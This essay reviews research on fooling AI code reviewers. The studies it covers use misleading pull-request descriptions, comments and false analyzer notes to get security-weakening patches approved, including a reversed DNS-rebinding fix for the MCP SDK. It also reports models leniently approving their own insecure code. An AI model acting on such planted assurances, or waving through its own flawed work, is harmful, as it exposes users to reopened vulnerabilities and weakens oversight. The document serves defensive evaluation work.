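*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, February 2026) reported a more reassuring result. Thornton wrote 100 short vulnerable samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known flaw, and varied only the comments. In the main comparison, eight models looked for vulnerabilities in code without comments and in the same code with comments that gave false assurances, such as a claim that a security team had already reviewed it. Some comments also asked the reader not to report the flaw, and Thornton classes these as a form of prompt injection.

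The five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws in the bare code, and the three open ones found 53% to 72%. Misleading comments changed these rates by at most about five percentage points in either direction, and none of the eight changes was statistically significant. The weaker models were no easier to mislead than the stronger ones.

Models found more flaws than usual when the deceptive comments were more elaborate, but Thornton attributed most of this increase to the choice of samples. Only 30 samples had the elaborate comments, and those were easier to begin with.

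The lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out a small one. Each open model changed its answer on 22 to 29 of the 100 samples, with gains and losses almost balanced. Each model saw each version only once, so much of this may be random variation, which could hide a real average effect of a few percentage points. The commercial models changed far fewer answers, so the result for them is more convincing. A drop of 20 percentage points would have been easy to detect in any of the eight models.

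### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of models can't fully explain the gap between the two results, because Thornton's experiment and the one by Shahriar and colleagues both included Llama 3.3. Misleading comments lowered its detection rate by one percentage point in Thornton's experiment. In the other, reputation and earlier verdicts shifted its recall by 11 to 21 points on Python code and by more on C and C++. Part of the gap arises because Shahriar and colleagues compared reassuring words with alarming ones, while Thornton compared misleading comments with none. The rest probably comes from the design of the tests.

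The location of a claim may matter. A comment usually sits beside the lines it describes, so a false statement about a database query appears next to the query itself, while a description applies to the whole patch and shapes what the reviewer thinks the change is for before it reads any code. But some of the comments cited earlier approvals and protections elsewhere in the system, the same kinds of claim that worked well in SEVRA-BENCH. Location therefore can't explain everything unless models treat the same claim as more authoritative in a description than in a comment.

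The samples also differed, which seems more important. Thornton's were only 15 to 60 lines long, and static analysis could detect every flaw in them. A model can recognise a textbook mistake without relying much on what anyone says about it. The results from Shahriar and colleagues on flaws with recognisable patterns are consistent with this. So is the effect of the filter in SEVRA-BENCH, which retained only 65 pull requests with SQL injection, which has a familiar pattern, compared with 148 with out-of-bounds reads.

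Thornton also told the models to look for vulnerabilities, whereas the reviewers in SEVRA-BENCH got only a general request to review the change. A good explanation of a change's purpose may sway a reviewer who is judging whether the change is useful more than one who is looking for flaws. This may explain some of the gap between those two studies, but it can't explain the rest of the evidence, because Shahriar and colleagues and Alexopoulos and colleagues both asked about security and still found large shifts.

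Scoring may also have contributed. Thornton gave credit only when a response contained a keyword for the actual flaw, while the headline figures in the other experiments count any flag or rejection. The Sonnet and Opus figures suggest that reassurance can suppress many flags without much reducing the number of real flaws a model identifies. An experiment that scores only identification could therefore show little effect where one that counts verdicts would show a large one.

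Thornton advises practitioners to worry less about comments than about flaws that models miss anyway, such as race conditions, where the danger depends on the order of two events. This advice is reasonable for short pieces of code under an explicit security review. A pull request to a large project is closer to the conditions in SEVRA-BENCH, so its description deserves as much suspicion as the code.

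### When an AI wrote the patch

AI agents now draft a large share of the pull requests on GitHub, so reviewers will often know or guess that another model wrote a patch. A model's name could create a halo effect, as a person's can. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of AI judges of code, includes the model's name among the cues to test.

One of the 15 description styles in SEVRA-BENCH presented the patch as the routine work of an internal AI agent. This had little effect on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, but Grok Code Fast and GPT-5.4-nano tended to treat the AI label as a sign that the change was harmless and often approved it as a simplification. The descriptions also mentioned an automated workflow and drew attention to tests, so the label may not explain the whole effect. The patches were reversed human fixes, so the result shows how reviewers respond to a claim of AI authorship, not how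 they judge code that a model wrote.

Some evidence suggests that models favor their own work. Earlier research found this bias most clearly when models judged free-form text, according to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026). In the paper's own test of four models on a revision task with checkable instructions, the bias was weak or absent. Code review may be closer to the revision task, since a reviewer can check many of the claims about a patch.

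When AI models compare code without authors' names, they can appear to favour their own. *Style, Not Self* (2026) attributes much of this to a preference for documentation. When only one of two solutions had a written explanation of what the code did, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. When the two solutions came from two other companies' models, it still chose the documented one 76% of the time. DeepSeek, whose own code is terse, preferred its rivals' solutions. A reviewer with this preference might favour any patch with polished documentation, whoever wrote it.

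An AI reviewer's verdict can depend more on where a patch appears in the conversation than on who is named as its author. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions, including patches. The models rated the same patch more leniently when it appeared as something they had just produced than when it came from the user in a new conversation. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch didn't have this effect.

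The leniency was greatest for bad patches. When a model rated patches in a new conversation, a randomly chosen patch that passed its tests had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that failed. The chance fell to 89% when the model rated its own patch in the same response that produced it. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after following planted instructions. A project that asks a coding agent to approve its own work at the end of the same conversation will therefore get a weaker check than the agent's scores on other people's patches suggest.

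Shahriar and colleagues did not test for self-serving bias, which is judgment distorted by a personal stake in the outcome. They considered it a poor fit for a single verdict on code. It would be more relevant to a patch that loosened the AI reviewer's own instructions or gave another agent wider permissions. The patches in SEVRA-BENCH reopened ordinary vulnerabilities, so they can't show whether a reviewer would judge such a change more leniently.

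## Checking a patch's claims against the code

In SEVRA-BENCH, reviewers often accepted claims they couldn't check, and some they could have checked. Melo and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to list the pull request's claims first, then test each one against the diff, the surrounding code, the tests, the project's history or independent evidence. They didn't build a reviewer that works this way. A later study tried something similar with notes from a static analysis tool, and the results were mixed.

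### An order of scrutiny

Some claims in a security patch take much less work to check than others. The steps below start with what a reviewer can check from the diff alone and end with a decision that requires more than code. Some evidence supports each step, but none of these studies tested the whole sequence.

The reviewer checks what the diff removes before weighing the stated reason for removing it. AI reviewers are fairly good at this. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested Claude Code and CodeRabbit on patches that reversed 33 real security fixes. When the description named only the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 patches and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. CodeRabbit approved the other three because of a bug in its review process, and rejected them once the researchers worked around it.

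Unlike SEVRA-BENCH, these tests left the project's history in place, so a reviewer could discover that the deleted lines had been a security fix. Written policies also helped. Claude Code objected to one patch because it broke a rule in the project's database security guide.

The reviewer should next check whether the stated weakness exists. A published advisory is good evidence, and an input that triggers the flaw is better. A model's impression is weaker evidence, because models often report flaws that aren't there. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined false alarms on files that developers had already fixed. The model had overlooked a check in the code in 40% of cases and misdescribed what the code did in 39%. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, reported an impossible overflow in the image-processing program ImageMagick because it misread the order in which C converts and multiplies two numbers.

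If the weakness is real, the reviewer checks whether the patch removes it. Testing the patch against the input that triggers the weakness is a start, but many of the AI-written fixes in PatchBench stopped that input and failed against close variants. The reviewer also needs to know which cases the fix leaves out, since a sound fix can still leave some users unprotected.

A claim that other code already provides the protection takes more work to verify, and reviewers in SEVRA-BENCH often didn't do that work. The reviewer has to trace the path an attacker's input would take and find the check on that path. Finding a function with the right name isn't enough, because the function may never run on that input.

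The reviewer then asks whether the patch does more than the fix needs. Melo and colleagues cite a study of Google's Chromium OS project, which reported that vulnerabilities become harder to find as a change spans more files and directories. Asking the submitter to move unrelated edits into a separate pull request takes little effort. That request would have been reasonable at myNetwork, where the crash fix worked but the rest of the patch contained malware.

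Last, the reviewer checks who gains authority from the patch. An AI reviewer can spot an edit to the list of maintainers, the address for vulnerability reports or its own instructions, but it can't tell from the code whether the person gaining authority should be trusted. This matters even when every other check passes, because Jia Tan's early patches to xz were sound. After the xz attack, the OpenSSF and OpenJS foundations advised having a second developer review even a maintainer's changes, and that advice is most useful here.

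### The DNS rebinding patch

One of the 33 patches was for the Python SDK for MCP, the standard for connecting models to outside tools. Developers use the SDK to build MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to a model. The researchers ran their tests on isolated copies, so nobody submitted the patch to the real project.

Many developers run an MCP server on their own computer and expect only local programs to reach it. But in a DNS rebinding attack, as Model Context Protocol's *middleware/hostHeaderValidation* explains, an attacker points a website's domain name at the visitor's own computer, and the browser then lets the malicious site communicate with the local server. The usual defence is for the server to refuse requests meant for a host name it doesn't recognise.

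Before version 1.23.0, the SDK left this defence off by default. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, a malicious website could use a server's tools on the user's behalf if the server ran over HTTP without authentication and its developer hadn't configured the defence. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2025-66416 Detail*, lists GitHub's severity score of 7.6 out of 10. Version 1.23.0 turned the defence on automatically for local servers unless their developers chose other settings, according to the release history of Model Context Protocol.

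The test patch reversed this fix, but its description said the change prevented DNS rebinding. Claude Code rejected the patch, warning that "the actual code changes remove all automatic protection." The first row of the table contains the description's explicit claim. Anyone who accepted the patch as a security fix would also be accepting the claims in the other rows.

| Claim | Evidence that settles it | Finding |
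|---|---|---|
| The patch adds protection | The diff, which deletes the code that turns protection on | False |
| The SDK has this weakness | The advisory, and the code as it stood before the patch | The threat is real, but the developers had already dealt with it for ordinary local servers |
| Local servers are protected after the merge | The code that checks incoming requests | False unless the developer turns protection on by hand |
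| The project's tests support the change | The tests that came with the real fix, which check that protection comes on for local servers | False, because the patch has to delete these tests or fail them |
| Nobody gains authority over the project | The list of changed files | True, though malicious websites gain access to some users' servers |

The claim about local servers would be easy to get wrong. In the SDK's current source code, Model Context Protocol's *transport_security*, the settings for this defence have it on by default, and a reviewer could reasonably stop reading there. But if a developer supplies no settings at all, the code that checks requests creates its own with the defence off, so that older programs keep working. It therefore wouldn't provide a fallback if someone removed the automatic protection. (The version in the test may have differed in its details.)

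The real fix also had gaps. Its developers first covered two ways of addressing the local computer and added a third before the release. According to OSV, people who build servers from the SDK's lower-level parts should still configure the defence themselves. A patch that extended the automatic protection to those servers could truthfully have the same description as the one Claude Code rejected, so a reviewer would have to read the diff to tell them apart.

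The rejection is only partly reassuring, because Claude Code approved the same diff when the description just named the changed files. The deleted protection was visible in both cases, but Claude Code objected only when the description contradicted the change. Alexopoulos and colleagues attribute the approval to the limited scope of the weakness, which affects only a setup that MCP's own guidance advises against.

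### *Trusting the Tool*: false assurances and false alarms

Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that models tended to check claims that code was dangerous but accept claims that it was safe without checking them.

The models in Liu and Gao's study audited single C and C++ functions, not pull requests. With each function, the model usually got notes from a static analysis tool that Liu and Gao had built. For each risky operation, such as reading from a list at a given position, the notes listed which conditions the code guaranteed and which it didn't. The functions came in pairs, one vulnerable and one patched, from PrimeVul, a public dataset of real fixes. The study, published in October 2026, covers 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four Chinese companies, and 16,572 audits.

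Liu and Gao kept the code the same and varied the notes in six ways. In four of them, a model got no notes, all the true notes, only the true notes about operations near the fix, or only true notes about other operations. In the other two, the model was told either that a vulnerable function contained the missing check (a false assurance) or that a patched function lacked a check it had (a false alarm). The model could disprove the false notes by reading the function. In one false assurance, for example, the model was told that a particular line checked a value, but that line only returned an error code.

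Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Liu and Gao measured the harm from false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations. False assurances lowered the detection of vulnerable functions by 11 points for DeepSeek's deepseek-chat. In a later replication with seven new models, false assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 points for four of them, with the largest drops for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

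False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations, and they sometimes raised it. The model deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of patched functions when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms.

The models' answers suggest why. When told that a check was missing, a model typically went to the line in question, found the check and dismissed the note. It more often repeated the note as fact when told that a check was present. deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Alibaba's qwen-plus, however, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms. False assurances didn't mislead it on the first set of functions, but they lowered its score by 11 points on a later set.

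Liu and Gao tested whether it is simply harder to show that a check is absent than to find one that exists. They asked deepseek-chat to check every note and do nothing else, and it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it had mostly been able to check assurances but hadn't done so. Some difference remained, since among 57 pairs it refuted every false assurance about the vulnerable version in 36 cases and every false alarm about the patched version in 48.

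#### Measuring deference in both directions

Accuracy can hide deference. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable loses little to a false assurance, and a false alarm can't push it much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward what the note said:

Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions

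Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for patched functions

Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The asymmetry is zero if a model follows both kinds of false note equally. It averaged 0.16 across the seven new models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive in six of them. False assurances moved verdicts toward "safe" by 0.11 on average, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. Liu and Gao set this hypothesis and the analysis before running the new models, but recorded the plan only internally.

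This qualifies Shahriar and colleagues' comparison of reassuring context to a volume knob. If notes only made models more or less willing to flag code, false notes should have had similar effects whether they encouraged flagging or discouraged it. The difference may be that a model can check a note about a particular line, but not a sentence about the author's seniority.

A security patch usually comes with both kinds of claim, a warning about the old code and an assurance about the new. If the same pattern holds for pull requests, which Liu and Gao didn't test, an AI reviewer will examine the alleged flaw more carefully than the alleged fix. They also ran most of the models with step-by-step reasoning modes turned off and tested none from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so we don't know how large the effect is in today's leading reviewers.

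### Instructions to be skeptical, and a separate check

In Liu and Gao's tests, telling the model not to trust the notes did not reliably improve detection. Their best attempt relabelled each assurance as something the tool reported and the model still had to verify. On the functions they used to choose this wording, deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Asking the model to quote the relevant code before relying on a note had no significant effect, and neither did printing the cited line next to the note, even though the line contradicted it.

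Checking the notes separately from the audit worked better. One request tests every note against the code, and a second performs the audit with a list of the notes that the code contradicts. Liu and Gao chose this method on one set of functions, then tested it once on 300 unseen pairs. When the notes gave false assurances, the method raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66%. It did not lower detection when the notes were true.

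For qwen-plus, neither the gain from 78% to 84% nor the five-point drop in detection with true notes was statistically significant. The method is promising, but it has clearly worked for only one model, and that model still missed a third of the vulnerable functions.

In the development tests, deleting the contradicted notes helped about half as much as listing them as contradicted. The checking step was also biased toward declaring code safe. It wrongly refuted 45% of the tool's true warnings but only 2% of its true assurances, so a project that let it discard warnings could lose real ones.

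### How the remedies compare

The other two studies tested different remedies on different code and used different measures, so the rows of this table can't be ranked against each other.

| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the description | Alexopoulos and colleagues | Misleading patches that escaped rejection fell from 17 to 5 of 17 for Claude Code, and from 15 to 11 of 16 for CodeRabbit |
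| Hide the description, commit message and comments | Alexopoulos and colleagues | The same counts fell to 1 of 17 and 3 of 16 |
| Remove comments | Thornton | DeepSeek Chat's detection fell from 93% to 89%, while two of the other three models did slightly better |
| Add static analysis findings | Thornton | Detection reached 96.9%, and models found 47% of the flaws they had missed |
| Ask the model to verify assurances | Liu and Gao | A large gain at first, which they couldn't reproduce |
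| Verify each note separately | Liu and Gao | A gain of 12 points for one model and no significant gain for another |

Thornton recommends adding static analysis findings, which helped much more in Thornton's test than true notes did in Liu and Gao's, where they hardly helped. The difference is probably due to the samples. Every one of Thornton's samples had a flaw that static analysis could detect, so a hint about it was always worth following. Thornton didn't measure false positives, so the test doesn't show what happens when the tool wrongly flags sound code. Liu and Gao included patched functions, which an overly suspicious model can misjudge.

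Thornton's hints were warnings, which models tend to check. That fits Liu and Gao's conclusion that passing a model an analysis tool's guarantee of safety is riskier than passing it a warning. A project can follow both pieces of advice by giving its reviewer the tool's warnings and making sure that someone or something verifies the tool's guarantees.

Simple instructions did somewhat better in Thornton's study. When the prompt described all comments as untrustworthy, adversarial comments caused 4 misses instead of 14. But adversarial comments had no significant overall effect even without the instruction, so there was little room for improvement.

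### Should a reviewer see the description at all?

Reviewers should arguably not see a patch's description, because nothing written about code changes whether it is vulnerable. A reviewer that never sees an invented approval can't defer to it, and so doesn't need the skill to resist it. The evidence for hiding descriptions is also fairly strong. When the description, commit message and comments were all hidden, Claude Code and CodeRabbit rejected every misleading patch except the four that they had also approved with a neutral description. Hiding the description alone wasn't enough for CodeRabbit, because either the commit message or the comments could still mislead it.

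Liu and Gao cite *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), a study of misleading comments, as further support. It found that separating code from comments that a model can't verify was a better defence than telling the model to distrust them.

The main objection to hiding a patch's claims is that the reviewer then can't notice when the code contradicts them. For example, Claude Code rejected the DNS rebinding patch when it could read a description promising the protection that the diff removed, but approved the patch when the researchers hid the description, commit message and comments.

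That is only one patch, and hiding the text exposed 28 others. But the comparison is lopsided, because Alexopoulos and colleagues hid the text only for patches that had already misled the reviewer, not for those that a false description had given away. The 28 cases therefore show that hiding the text works when the description would otherwise mislead the reviewer, but they don't show how many patches with clumsy descriptions it would let through.

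They also didn't test hiding on honest patches, which are presumably most of what a project receives. A reviewer who doesn't know what a change is for can't tell whether it does the job. DeepSeek Chat's detection fell when Thornton removed comments, which is a small sign of this problem. Thornton attributes the fall to the loss of helpful context.

Reviewing the patch twice, first without the description and then with it, would avoid much of the dilemma. If an objection from either pass counts, a persuasive description can't cancel problems found in the first pass, and the reviewer can still catch problems that the description reveals in the second. Both studies of single code samples tested a similar approach. Thornton ran models with and without comments, counted a flaw as detected if either run found it, and got a detection rate of 96.1%. Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat audit each function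 before seeing the notes and then reconsider. This did little against false assurances, but it was the only method that made true notes measurably useful. Neither study used pull request descriptions. Counting objections from both passes would presumably add false alarms.

### When an AI approval should count

An AI reviewer's approval shouldn't be enough for a change that gives someone authority, however well the model reads code. The decision is about a person, and most of the relevant information is outside the code. Melo and colleagues note that their reviewers couldn't see an author's reputation, the identity of the maintainers or the project's private history. Many deployed reviewers have the same limits. An AI reviewer can list what the submitter would gain and leave the decision to someone responsible for the project.

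Changes to a program's defences are a harder case. Few people can judge them, a slow review leaves users exposed, and nobody has shown that an ordinary human reviewer would do better than an AI. Alexopoulos and colleagues expect that people would find their misleading descriptions suspicious, but they didn't test this on people. An experienced maintainer missed the typo that disabled xz's sandbox. The assumption that humans are more accurate therefore can't justify a rule that a human must approve every such change.

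The better argument against relying on the AI is how easily it approved patches in these tests. When the submitter could keep revising the text around a patch, Claude Code eventually approved all 17 patches and CodeRabbit 15 of 16. Detailed public feedback can also help a bad-faith submitter. When the researchers repeated the reviews of patches that had got through, Claude Code approved them again only 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. The models behind these reviewers are now about a year old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

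The only patch that CodeRabbit never approved reintroduced a function that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged that function every time, regardless of the patch's description. A fixed rule like this catches only the problems it was written to detect, but a submitter can't change its result by describing the patch differently.

Melo and colleagues consider it unsafe to treat an AI approval as proof of vetting unless the review process verifies the claims behind it. By that standard, an approval could be enough for a change to a defence if it rested on evidence that anyone could reproduce, such as a test that fails before the patch and passes after it, along with a build showing that the other protections are still on. The approval would then add little to the evidence, which is probably right. None of the remedies in these studies is reliable enough to replace such evidence.

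Alexopoulos and colleagues go further and suggest that projects could stop running AI security reviews on pull requests from untrusted contributors, because the reviews may create false confidence. That seems to give up too much. The same reviewers rejected nearly every patch that came with a neutral description, and even an unreliable reviewer's objection is useful because it points to a line that a person can check. An approval offers reassurance without pointing to anything specific to check, and Liu and Gao note that people who work with automated tools also tend to stop checking once the tool has reassured them.

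A project can therefore let an AI reviewer block changes to security defences but not approve them. The file-path limit on Copilot's approvals partly supports this, but it protects only the defences someone has listed, and a check on user input can be in almost any file.

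## Measuring an AI reviewer's skepticism

An AI reviewer that objects to every patch will block every attack, but it will also block every repair. Skepticism is useful only if it depends on the evidence, so that the reviewer objects more often to bad patches than to sound ones. A test that contains only bad patches can't measure this, because a reviewer that tends to object regardless of the evidence can score just as well.

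### Discrimination and readiness to object

Four measures help to separate the two:

Recall = bad patches flagged ÷ all bad patches

False positive rate = sound patches flagged ÷ all sound patches

Precision = bad patches flagged ÷ all patches flagged

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(30%) is about −0.52.

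The discrimination index, d′, comes from signal detection theory, which models a reviewer as giving each patch a suspicion score and flagging those above a threshold. d′ is the difference between the average scores of bad and sound patches, measured in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold makes the reviewer flag more patches of both kinds but leaves d′ unchanged.

Take two imaginary reviewers:

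| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12% |
| d′ | 1.28 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.8 | 0.67 − (−1.17) ≈ 1.8 |
| Precision, if half the patches are bad | 75% | 86% |

The two reviewers are almost equally good at telling bad patches from sound ones, and differ mainly in how readily they flag patches. The strict reviewer therefore has much higher recall but lower precision. If it raised its threshold until it flagged only 12% of sound patches, the theory predicts that it would catch about 74% of the bad ones, almost exactly the same share as the lenient reviewer.

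*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with real models, which had to decide whether a task called for a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, when tasks that needed the tool and tasks that didn't were weighted equally. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The paper measures this reluctance with the criterion, c = −½[z(recall) + z(false positive rate)], which is higher for a more reluctant model. The strict reviewer's criterion is −0.38 and the lenient one's is 0.25. Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion calculated this way depends on a benchmark's mix of examples, so it isn't comparable across benchmarks.

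The simple formula for d′ assumes that the scores of bad and sound patches are equally spread, so small differences in d′ between a strict reviewer and a lenient one mean little. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that researchers can get a measure that doesn't need this assumption by using confidence ratings instead of yes-or-no answers.

Many attempts to make models more careful seem mostly to move the threshold. Shahriar and colleagues found this when they varied the context around code. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 13 models. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how to protect models from misinformation, found that most countermeasures changed models' readiness to object more than their discrimination, and warns of "indiscriminate skepticism." However, encouraging skepticism without examples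 appeared to improve discrimination in one of the study's three models.

### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Even a reviewer that is very good at telling malicious pull requests from benign ones can raise mostly false alarms when malicious ones are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 pull requests a week, two of them malicious, and its reviewer flags 95% of malicious pull requests and 0.5% of benign ones. On average, it would raise about 50 false alarms a week and about two correct ones.

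True alarms: 2 × 95% = 1.9

False alarms: 9,998 × 0.5% ≈ 50

Precision: 1.9 ÷ 51.9 ≈ 4%

So the company gets about 50 false alarms for every two true ones, even though the reviewer's d′ is about 4.2. The strict reviewer from the table would raise about 3,000 false alarms a week. Security staff could probably investigate 50 alarms a week, or ten per working day. But if each alarm blocked a merge until someone responded, 50 sound patches a week would be delayed.

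Real attacks can be rarer than this. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* includes a queue of 26,680 commits from the programming language PHP, of which two were malicious. Someone pushed them in March 2021 under the names of two PHP maintainers, disguised as typo fixes. A 0.5% false positive rate would mean about 133 false alarms in that queue. Lily, a backdoor detector described in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), has an average detection rate of 90% on commits and a false alarm rate of 0.2%. At that false alarm rate, it would still raise about 53 false alarms in the PHP queue.

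Precision depends heavily on what the reviewer is looking for. In Li and colleagues' survey figures, about 12% of security patches were defective. A reviewer that found those defects with 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate would be right in about 96% of its objections. The same error rates give a precision of 4% or 96%, depending on how common bad patches are, so precision measured on equal numbers of bad and sound patches is a poor guide to precision in daily use.

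Plain accuracy is even less informative. In the company with 10,000 pull requests, a reviewer that approved everything would be 99.98% accurate.

### What a sound test needs

Melo and colleagues call SEVRA-BENCH's two scores the refusal rate (how often a reviewer rejects a bad patch) and the security reason rate (how often it does so because of the actual vulnerability). *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a later benchmark, MALPR-BENCH, which meets some needs that SEVRA-BENCH doesn't.

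| What a sound test needs | SEVRA-BENCH | MALPR-BENCH |
|---|---|---|
| The same code under different descriptions | 15 misleading styles | One description per patch |
| True and false claims about the same operation | False claims only | No |
| Sound security fixes as controls | None | 50 |
| Credit only for naming the actual flaw | Security reason rate only | A separate score |
| Repeated runs | One run | Two runs on some patches |
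| Cases the models haven't seen | Public fixes | 12 newly found flaws, the rest public |

Varying a patch's description while keeping the code the same reveals a framing effect, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell true claims from false ones. Testing for that ability requires a true and a false claim about the same operation, as in Liu and Gao's experiment. If every claim in a test is false, a reviewer that distrusts all claims will seem discerning.

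#### Sound patches as controls

SEVRA-BENCH has no sound patches, so its refusal rate measures recall, but it can't provide the false positive rate that is also needed to calculate d′. The security reason rate only partly solves this. It gives no credit to a reviewer that rejects every patch over style, but a reviewer that names the real flaw in every bad patch and also invents flaws in sound ones would still score 100%.

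*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test without sound cases can miss. The researchers asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, and varied how thoroughly the recommender claimed to have verified its choice. Overall, the models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations however detailed the claims were. But as the claims grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The two Claude models barely changed. A test with only wrong recommendations would have given all five models nearly perfect scores.

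Sound security fixes are the best controls for testing a security reviewer, because they touch the same sensitive code as the bad patches. MALPR-BENCH has 89 bad pull requests. Some reverse a real fix, and others leave out part of one. Each of the 50 controls contains the complete fix that corresponds to one of the bad pull requests.

Chen, Wang and colleagues used the benchmark to test PRGuard, a reviewer they built that looks for possible vulnerabilities and then checks each one against the code. They ran it with two different models and got the following results on 63 bad patches and the 50 controls.

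| Model | Bad patches blocked | Sound fixes blocked | d′ (calculated from these counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 49 of 63 | 4 of 50 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43 of 63 | 5 of 50 | 1.8 |

Fifty controls are enough to show whether a reviewer objects to everything, but too few to measure a low false positive rate precisely. If a reviewer blocks four of 50 sound fixes, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The results for incomplete fixes are even less certain. With GPT-5.5, PRGuard blocked four of seven incomplete fixes and two of the seven complete versions.

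#### Controls that turn out to be flawed

Some patches that a benchmark labels sound may have real defects, so a reviewer that correctly reports those defects loses points. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found many such cases while repeating an experiment by Jin and Chen with six newer models. The models reviewed short Python and Java programs, not security patches. For one of the original sets of programs, the code meant to confirm the labels never ran its tests.

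After Farrag corrected the labels with stronger tests, the models still rejected 16.0% of the supposedly correct programs when they had to explain each objection and propose a fix. Further checks showed that about 70% of these rejections were of programs with a real defect, though some of those programs failed only at numeric extremes. Removing the defective programs and restoring a few that had been wrongly excluded lowered the false rejection rate to 5.9%.

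When the models had to give only a verdict, the rate was 3.7%. They missed about 1% of the buggy programs either way, so asking for an explanation and a fix seems to have made them slightly more likely to object without making them noticeably better at finding bugs.

#### Naming the right flaw

A reviewer that blocks a bad patch for the wrong reason may only delay the harm, because the author can fix the reported problem and leave the real one. MALPR-BENCH therefore separately scores whether the reviewer blocked the patch, named the actual vulnerability, and supported its finding with evidence from the repository.

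On 31 bad patches, CodeRabbit blocked 24 but named the vulnerability in only 16. One of the patches let users of one project resume another project's saved work and see its contents. CodeRabbit blocked it over an unrelated concern about how the program displayed secrets. PRGuard, running on DeepSeek, blocked 22 and named the vulnerability in 22.

The comparison is biased towards PRGuard, however, because PRGuard itself had discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities when running on GPT-5.5. Both systems named the vulnerability in 12 of the other 19 cases. The results are therefore weak evidence that PRGuard diagnoses vulnerabilities better than CodeRabbit, though they are good evidence that a reviewer can reach the correct verdict with a wrong diagnosis.

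#### Chance and familiarity

An AI reviewer can give different verdicts on the same patch. When Chen, Wang and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on 44 bad pull requests, as many as a quarter of the verdicts changed. Whether it named the right vulnerability changed in only about 7% of cases. A test that runs each case once can still give a fair average over many patches, but it can't show whether the verdict on a particular patch changed because of the description or by chance.

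A reviewer can look better than it is when tested on cases from its training data. SEVRA-BENCH uses public fixes that models may have seen, so Melo and colleagues expect that reviewers could do worse on new vulnerabilities. The 12 vulnerabilities that PRGuard discovered avoid this problem, but they are too few to show whether reviewers do worse on new ones.

### Datadog's malicious-code detector

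Datadog, the monitoring company, has published error rates for BewAIre, its AI reviewer, which checks nearly 10,000 pull requests a week for malicious code. Datadog also offers this detection to customers, so it has an interest in reporting good results.

Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues described the original version in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (October 2025). Early prototypes wrongly flagged over 10% of pull requests, or about 1,000 a week at Datadog's current volume. Six months of work on the instructions and test data cut this to 0.03%, or about three a week.

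On a test set of several hundred pull requests, Datadog's system had accuracy above 99.3% and balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall (the share of malicious pull requests caught) and the share of benign ones correctly cleared. Datadog uses it because benign pull requests vastly outnumber malicious ones, so a system can miss a large share of the malicious ones and still have high accuracy. A balanced accuracy of 93.5% guarantees a recall of only 87%, so the system may have missed as many as one in eight malicious pull requests in the test.

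The 0.03% false-alarm rate can't come from a test set of that size, because one false alarm would put the rate above 0.1%. It probably comes from the months when BewAIre ran on Datadog's real pull requests and security staff checked every alert. Checking alerts reveals false alarms, but not attacks that didn't trigger an alert.

#### From 17 false positives to none

Datadog later added a second stage, described in *From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, 2026). A cheap model screens every change, and a stronger model investigates only the changes that the first finds suspicious. The stronger model uses tools to read files, compare commits, and look up the author's history and the packages involved.

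On 690 test diffs, adding the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false positives from 17 to zero. Those accuracies correspond to 18 errors with the first stage alone and one error with both stages, so one malicious change was missed in each case. This fits the design, because the second stage can clear a sound patch that the first stage flagged but can't catch a malicious one that the first stage missed.

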